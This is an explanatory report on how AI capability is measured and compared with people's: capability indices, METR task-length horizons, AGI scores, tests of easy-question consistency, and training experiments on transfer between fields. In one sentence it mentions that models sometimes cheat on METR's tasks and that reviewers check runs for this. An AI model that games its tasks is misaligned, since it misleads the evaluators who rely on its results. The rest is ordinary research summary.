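GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher ECI than GPT-6 Astra, but also a higher hallucination rate. If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with a 59% hallucination rate gives 236 wrong answers and 164 "I don't know" responses to the other 400, while one with a 4% rate gives 16 wrong answers and 384 "I don't know" responses. Both are 60% accurate, but a lawyer who has to check every citation would much prefer the second.

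## Measuring people and AI systems on the same scale

To claim that AI has passed human experts in general, we need a scale that measures both people and models. But people and models find different things hard. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected human scores on many AI benchmarks. The average person solves 77% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, and science and engineering graduates solve 98%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, people who have or are working towards a PhD in another field score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models answer graduate science questions well but fail puzzles that most people find easy.

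No single order of difficulty fits both patterns. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the more capable test-taker has the higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty and slope. If a person beats a model on the puzzles and the model beats the same person on the science questions, the formula would require each to be more capable than the other. Noise could explain a small reversal, but not one of fifty percentage points.

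### The general factor in people

A single score summarises ability better in people than in AI systems. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern general intelligence, or g. The most widely used account, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, is based on more than a century of factor analysis. It puts g at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, which cover dozens of narrow ones.

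However, a general factor only describes how the members of a group differ from one another. These six imaginary test-takers show how it can fail between groups:

| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 100 | 40 |
| Model 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 70 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 80 |

The puzzle and science scores rise together perfectly among the people and among the models. Across all six, the correlation is −0.79. We could rank the people by one number and the models by another, but we couldn't merge the two rankings without deciding how much weight to give puzzles and science.

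People and models can do poorly on different parts of the same test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave three psychological tests to models and to small groups of people. People solved about 44% of the pattern puzzles with letters and symbols, while an earlier study found that people solved 81% of the versions with shapes. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with images. In the search for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record but often failed to use it when the boxes appeared only as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image, although the text added no information.

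Only eleven people took the token test, so the human averages are rough. But the reversal is large, and it violates measurement invariance, which requires items to have about the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems.

### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of the Epoch index that gives each test-taker four skills instead of one capability. It treats nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. The groups, or tiers, range from average people through skilled generalists to experts in a field, top performers and committees of experts, and two of them consist of high-school students. In simplified form, the expected score on a benchmark is

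g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's skills, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that skill, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the usual S-shaped curve.

Suppose a person has an ability of 2 in puzzle-solving and −1 in science, and a model has −1 in puzzle-solving and 2 in science. On a puzzle test that depends only on puzzle-solving, with no guessing and a difficulty of 0, the person should score 88% and the model 27%. On an equally difficult four-option science test that depends only on science ability, the model should score 91% and the person 45%. The formula can therefore place the person ahead on one test and the model ahead on the other.

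It also assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. That is doubtful for a question about a chemical diagram, because knowing chemistry doesn't help someone who can't read the diagram. The lab tried a version in which doing well on a benchmark requires all its skills, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions made worse predictions.

The lab compared four skills with one by leaving out each score in turn and calculating how probable it was given the other scores. The sum of the log probabilities was about 1,000 higher with four skills than with one, with a standard error of 33. With three skills, it was 191 lower than with four, so most of the gain came from the first two extra skills. This is strong evidence against a single scale for people and models.

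The lab named each skill, or axis, after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (simple visual physics) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous science) | Above all nine tiers |
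| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA (older question-answering tests) | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has tested the newest models |

The axis names suggest broader abilities than the tests can measure. On the science axis, every model since 2023 ranks above every human tier, including committees of experts, though few scientists would have chosen a 2023 chatbot over such a committee. According to the lab, this is because the benchmarks reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. For example, experts with PhDs score 43% on the chemistry questions in WMDP, and the best model scores 81%.

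The lab extended recent trends to predict that models would reach the expert tier on fluid intelligence in spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on agentic capabilities by mid-2027. The first prediction may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series as the puzzles that define the fluid intelligence axis.

#### Six scores for four skills

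Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table of scores contain a number, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. Without further assumptions, different runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. It required that experts be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and that a committee be at least as good as its members. It also assumed that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, would probably improve on the one before, with larger gains after longer gaps. The first assumption alone still left two competing sets of axes. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes.

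The requirement about experts is close to assuming a general factor among people. It is reasonable for chemists taking a chemistry test, but they may not be better than other graduates at operating unfamiliar software. People with different skill levels mostly took different tests, so it would be hard to tell from the data if the assumption were wrong.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. On the agentic axis, they put people an average of 2.7 units lower than the other six runs did, which is more than eight times the maximum uncertainty the lab allowed for a well-estimated model (0.33). If these four runs are right, models will soon pass every human tier at agentic work. The four runs also put people 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence, which leaves the best models below the average person. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so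 we can't tell from the data whether the best models of August 2026 were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles.

Better human baselines would help more than better statistics. The average person's score on VPCT comes from three volunteers. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score for skilled generalists comes from one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics, and the score for experts comes from one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. For two tests of legal and financial work, the lab used the rate at which experts agreed as the score for a committee of experts, although experts can agree on a wrong answer.

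### Task length as a common unit

METR's time horizon uses people to measure the tasks, rather than giving people a score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long skilled professionals take to complete it. METR pays the professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. The mean excludes failed attempts, so a task that most experts fail can get the same length as one that they all finish.

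Each model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and reads the time horizon off it. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and each doubling of length halves its odds of success. It should succeed 67% of the time on one-hour tasks, 80% on half-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

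The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people. Human time doesn't fully determine how difficult a task is for a model. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully determined difficulty for models, the results would have been mixed on nearly all of these tasks.

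#### The latest values

The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in this table come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours |
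| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the longest tasks in the set, and METR can locate a model's limit only if the model fails enough tasks. Saturation therefore removes the upper bound on the estimate, whereas on most benchmarks it squeezes the top scores together. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

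*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time for time horizons at 3.6 months. The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so measuring one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off to try it.

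The measured speed of progress also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The ranges for the two post-2023 estimates overlap, so the difference may not be real. But a forecaster using the 131-day figure would expect seven doublings in about two and a half years, while one using the 165-day figure would expect fewer than six.

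#### Other kinds of work

A model with a one-week time horizon in software can't necessarily do a week of other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but different time horizons. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

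Most of METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with full instructions and results that a program can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would be faster. Models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests check it.

The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's research, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are still too few of these tasks to show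 a reliable trend.

### Converting capability into hours

If two scales measure the same thing, we should be able to convert one to the other. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a formula, and checked it on the rest. On their original scale, before Epoch AI changed the units, the result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

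The formula estimates a model's time horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability. GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, which gives about 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, which gives about 181 minutes. METR's estimates are 4 and 137 minutes, so the formula is nearly right for GPT-4 and about a third too high for GPT-5. Overall, it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

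The time horizon depends exponentially on capability, so a small error in estimated capability produces a large error in the time horizon. One more unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, and 0.2 units, about the gap that separated the top ten models in Ho and colleagues' data, doubles it.

The formula has held up fairly well for later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale and score 130 and 150 on the current one. If we use these two models to convert between the scales, Astra's 169 becomes about 3.45, and the formula predicts a time horizon of 57 hours, compared with METR's working week of about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has since changed its data and method, but an error of less than a factor of two is good for a prediction so far beyond GPT-5.

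This success doesn't prove that the two measures share a scale. Children's height and vocabulary both grow with age, so a formula could predict one from the other quite accurately, even though height doesn't measure language. Capability scores and time horizons have both risen steadily with each generation of models, so we should expect a close fit between them even if they measure different things.

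The conversion also fails for people. The skilled graduates who scored no better than chance on GPQA Diamond would get a very low capability score from that test alone. The formula would convert that score to a time horizon of a few minutes at most, even though many of them had completed a PhD, which takes years.

For models, the constants 3.69 and 4.58 are specific to METR's collection of tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In Faisal's account of the comparison, the real-world time horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, while the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times as long. Missing context may explain part of this gap, since an employee's request to an AI system rarely contains everything that METR's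 instructions do. Predicting performance on office work from a capability score would still require a different formula.

### A score based on human intelligence tests

Another approach starts from the abilities that psychologists have found in people and checks how many of them a model has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and weights each at 10%. The resulting AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

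| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

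Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and retain what was learned. They also got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its total is no guide to the best models of late 2026.

The limit of 10% per ability is useful because it prevents exceptional mathematics from masking a lack of memory. Mathematics here means arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks. A model that proves famous conjectures would score no higher in mathematics, but those results would raise its overall value on the Epoch index.

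Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. A system with full marks for everything scores 100% under any weights, but below that the total is a poor guide to what a system can do. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, but it could never learn a job. A blind lawyer would lose all ten points for visual processing and further points for visual working memory, but nobody would conclude that the lawyer was less than generally intelligent.

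#### Do human categories fit AI?

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) argues that applying Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to language models is a category error, because the theory describes minds that forget, have a small working memory and learn through a body. The paper also argues that the general factor in people reflects shared brain resources and genes, while a general factor among models reflects similar training data and design.

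Different causes don't rule out a common measure. We can compare the speeds of a horse and a car even though they move by different mechanisms. Reddy's experiments don't give the argument the support it lacks, because the published marking scheme gives full marks to both correct and incorrect answers, and the results on factual knowledge contradict the paper's example of how the marking worked.

A narrower version of the objection has better support. Psychologists group tests into one ability because people's scores on them rise and fall together, but the same tests may not belong together in AI. Working memory is an example. On the token test, Haznitrama and colleagues found no significant difference between people's scores with text and with images, while the models' scores often collapsed without text. On the AGI Score, GPT-5 gets full marks for working memory with text but only one of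 four points with images. A single working-memory score summarises a person's ability reasonably well but hides most of what a user would need to know about GPT-5's.

Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the narrower abilities separately. Readers can then use the categories as a checklist of things that people can do, without assuming that AI has the same mental structure. But relying more on the checklist makes the total score less important.

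### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably AI models solve easy problems, whereas most benchmarks test how hard a problem they can solve. Google published the benchmark, which has 544 questions in 20 categories, on 24 November 2026. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, described in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

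The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models attempt each question repeatedly. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each produced at least one correct answer in every family. They were consistently right across repeated tries and variants in an average of 85.8% of families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the share of families it solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

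Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. People also make slips and would score lower under such a rule. But when an adult reads the colours on one neon sign correctly, we can be fairly confident that they will read the next one correctly. One success is weaker evidence for a model, so a user who wants to automate thousands of such tasks needs to know the consistent score.

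Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread at the start. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about images, found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models, with perception errors causing 53% of them and abstract reasoning errors only 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer's models.

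On some other visual tasks, a model scored higher than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on the positions of objects in a scene after something had moved. People scored 87% and Astra 94% on questions such as which object is closer, and 71% and 86% on questions such as how many objects are near a given one. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so these gaps are only indicative. But the people's characteristic mistake was to answer as if nothing had moved. Even "visual ability" may be too broad a category for ranking people and models.

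The percentages in Humanity's First Exam also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. Each family of questions grew from one that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in May or June 2026, in a way that would seem absurd to an ordinary person. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 graduate-level questions, the organisers similarly rejected any question that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Both exams therefore contain more of the models' weak points than a random sample of easy or hard questions would. Google is continuing this selection with a public competition, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

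## Transfer between tasks: the arguments and the training experiments

AI models that do well in one field usually do well in others. This could be because training in one field helps in others, or because developers train their models in all of them. People argued about this long before there were capable language models to test. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out by training a model in one field and testing it in others.

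### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI system could improve so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. They argued about it in a long series of blog posts and in a live debate in 2011. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the design of its AI system and quickly pulls ahead. This scenario is much more likely if a single innovation can improve nearly every kind of thinking.

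In a 2011 blog post, Hanson compared an intelligence explosion to a "betterness explosion". Someone who discovered a general theory of betterness could use it to improve their health, their work and then the theory itself, until they could make everything better. Nobody expects this, because making a better car has little in common with making a better marriage. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word, meaning doing well on average across many mental tasks, and that we get better at those tasks through many separate improvements, most of which help with only a few.

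The comparison has a weakness, because cars and marriages share no mechanism, while one brain does all of a person's mental tasks, so a better memory could help with many of them. But a shared mechanism doesn't guarantee transfer between tasks. Improving a chess program does nothing for a spreadsheet on the same computer.

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that the brain has general mechanisms of reasoning that carry over to new fields. Our ancestors' brains evolved for finding food and living in groups, and much the same brains can now do nuclear physics, even though natural selection had no chance to add a special part for it. Hanson gives more credit to culture. People can copy one another's methods, so a physics student starts with thousands of ideas that other people took centuries to find.

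They returned to the question in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple method had done without centuries of human knowledge about Go and produced a stronger player within days. Hanson replied that computer science has always had occasional big advances on particular tasks. Go is a single task, and he thought the important question was whether one advance could give a system a lead on a wide range of tasks at once.

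AlphaZero, which followed two months later, partly supported each of their views. Its training method worked for three games, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but skill at one did not transfer to the others.

### Intelligence as a useful shorthand

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that "intelligence" is a useful concept in the way that "strength" is. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which is shorthand for saying he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and so on. It is much less clear whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at weightlifting. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but we can't say objectively whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

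Alexander supports this with two correlations. Verbal and mathematical SAT scores correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of people's left and right hands correlate at 0.76. He also cites what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that researchers who used more computing power and data repeatedly outperformed those who built expert knowledge of language or vision into their programs.

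A common reply is that people share a basic design and AI systems don't, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. GPT-4 might have got the top score in a written exam about football, but it couldn't have played the game. The two parts of the SAT are both written tests, so a strong correlation between them is little evidence of a correlation across more varied tasks. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because one model can now read, look at pictures, write programs and operate a computer.

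Even if Alexander is right, a useful concept doesn't guarantee transfer. People with a strong right hand usually have a strong left hand, but squeezing a rubber ball in the right hand every day strengthens the left far less. Alexander gives two different reasons why arm and leg strength go together: testosterone makes all muscles grow, and bodybuilders exercise all of them.

### Why score tables can't settle it

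Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two explanations for the large common factor in AI benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities. Published score tables look much the same in both worlds.

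Burnham thinks the history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo could only play Go, but early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. He treats "Claudiness", the pattern of Claude models being strong at operating computers and weaker at advanced mathematics, as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

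The difference matters for forecasts because in the contingent world, developers have to pay for progress in every field, so broad progress lasts only as long as they have the money. Burnham suggests checking whether general capability still predicts scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual. But outsiders don't know what the leading models were trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for those models. Researchers who train a model themselves at least know what they added to its training.

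### How to test for transfer

Most experiments start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training as an assistant. Researchers train a copy on one field, test it in other fields, and compare its results with the original's. Many use Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download and modify.

There are two main ways to train the copy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions, and a program checks the answers. A popular form of RL called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt an "advantage":

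A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

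### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in both ways. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
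| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics. The RL copy also improved on every other test in the table, while the SFT copy got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 existing models.

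This is probably because SFT trains a model to write like its teacher, while RL adjusts what the model already writes. Huan and colleagues asked both copies for a resignation email and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the RL copy's email and 158 in the SFT copy's. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are useful for solving a hard equation but not for writing a resignation email.

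To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the RL copy and the four tests of other reasoning (the middle four in the table), this index is about 80%. Nearly all of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose to six times its starting value. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15%. The base model's ACPBench score of 10.7% is so low that the model may often have failed to answer in the required form. Either kind of training could have fixed that without improving its planning.

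#### Longer training and more data

Imitation may still produce transfer if training runs longer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions from a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, they too found weak transfer and some losses. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other fields often fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

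They also trained copies on other data. One set had the same mathematics problems with only the final step-by-step solution, not the long exploration before it. Another used Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics with full reasoning | Mathematics with final solutions only | Countdown with full reasoning |
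|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

Countdown contains no science and hardly any mathematics, but training on it raised the science score by nine points. The habit of trying an approach, checking it, and going back if it fails probably carried over. This is fairly good evidence for Yudkowsky's general mechanisms. Training on programming with full reasoning had an even larger effect on mathematics, raising the AIME score to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from training on mathematics itself.

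Transfer depended on the quality of the solutions and the strength of the model. When Ren and colleagues used human-written solutions of mixed quality for the same mathematics problems, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even with the good solutions. It seems to have learned to write at length like its teacher but not to reason better.

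In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined another difference between the two methods in earlier comparisons, where the SFT copy often saw one correct solution per problem while the RL copy trained on many attempts. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on mathematics, which raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of more general reasoning. SFT with one solution per problem gave similar results in mathematics but less transfer.

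They then ran SFT on as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000. Some 98,000 of these had wrong answers but may still have contained useful steps. SFT now transferred about as well as RL, and slightly better with the best mixture of data. Larger sets of solutions included more of the rare problem-solving methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other fields.

However, an RL-trained copy of the same model had written 90% of the best mixture. The experiment shows that a model can learn transferable skills by imitation, but not that developers could have skipped RL. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider literature as divided. It also reports that software bugs produced some of the gains that researchers had credited to new ways of combining SFT and RL.

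#### Knowledge or presentation

These experiments are easy to misread, as one of Hou and colleagues' results shows. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with up to ten options each, the base model scored 9.2%. It scored 45.7% after RL on mathematics and 1.1% after SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model. A model that had forgotten everything could still get about 10% by guessing, so the SFT copy must often have failed to give an answer the marking program could read. The base model may have had the same problem.

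Training on one task therefore sometimes appears to improve or harm performance on another when the model has only learned or forgotten how to present an answer properly. This is less of a concern for Ren and colleagues' results, because their base model already scored 61.8% on MMLU-Pro and mathematics training raised that score to 74.4%.

### Self-play on simple games

A language model's skill at games, unlike AlphaZero's, might be useful elsewhere, because the model handles every task as text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The models saw no mathematics problems during this training. The paper then tested them on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. As a control, it trained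 other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest Qwen model to 43.4. The results also depended on the opponent. Training failed when the opponent moved at random. The copy trained against a fixed Gemini model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play, perhaps because it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play the opponent improves as well, so the model kept winning only about half its games.

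Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for habits in the models' reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, presumably because few of the problems call for it. These results fit the idea that habits from the games carry over to mathematics, but the habits could also be a by-product of better reasoning.

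The last two models in the table, which had already had further training, gained much less. Self-play may therefore mostly have brought out abilities that the base models had learned from their original training text. Results on the games themselves are also consistent with this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest Qwen base model won 18.7% of its matches across six games, and self-play raised this to 59.5%. The ordinary assistant version, without this self-play, won 57.6%.

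### Which fields help others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields using Guru, a new collection of checkable tasks. They took 3,000 tasks from each field and used RL to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained until scores stopped rising, to make it less likely that the differences came from models learning the answer format.

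The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields. They improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it) mainly after training on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the base models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and training in other fields only helps a model use knowledge it already has.

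The clearest case is a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with RL on mathematics scored about 1% on it. A model from the same base, trained on all six Guru fields, scored 39%. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, those trained on mathematics again scored about 1%, while the one trained on Guru scored 45%.

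Giving models many attempts at each problem can help show whether training added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its Guru-trained version when each had 64 attempts, so it could already find the right answers but rarely did. On the logic puzzle, the Guru-trained models stayed ahead, which suggests they had learned something new.

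Some transfer was negative. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on mostly hard mathematics instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found losses outside mathematics at every checkpoint during RL on mathematics. After 100 steps, average accuracy had risen by 1.7 points within mathematics and fallen by 0.3 points elsewhere, and the gap grew with further training. The loss was small at that stage, but Huan and colleagues had found gains from very similar training, so we can't count on RL to produce positive transfer.

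#### The geometry of transfer

We can describe transfer in terms of gradients. A field's gradient, g, is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase its errors in that field fastest. Training takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction. A step on mathematics therefore changes the error in law by about

−η × (g for mathematics · g for law)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive and the model also improves at law. If they are at right angles, its performance in law doesn't change, and if they point in opposite directions, it gets worse. In Burnham's deep world, nearly all pairs of fields would have similar gradients. In his contingent world, most pairs would be close to right angles.

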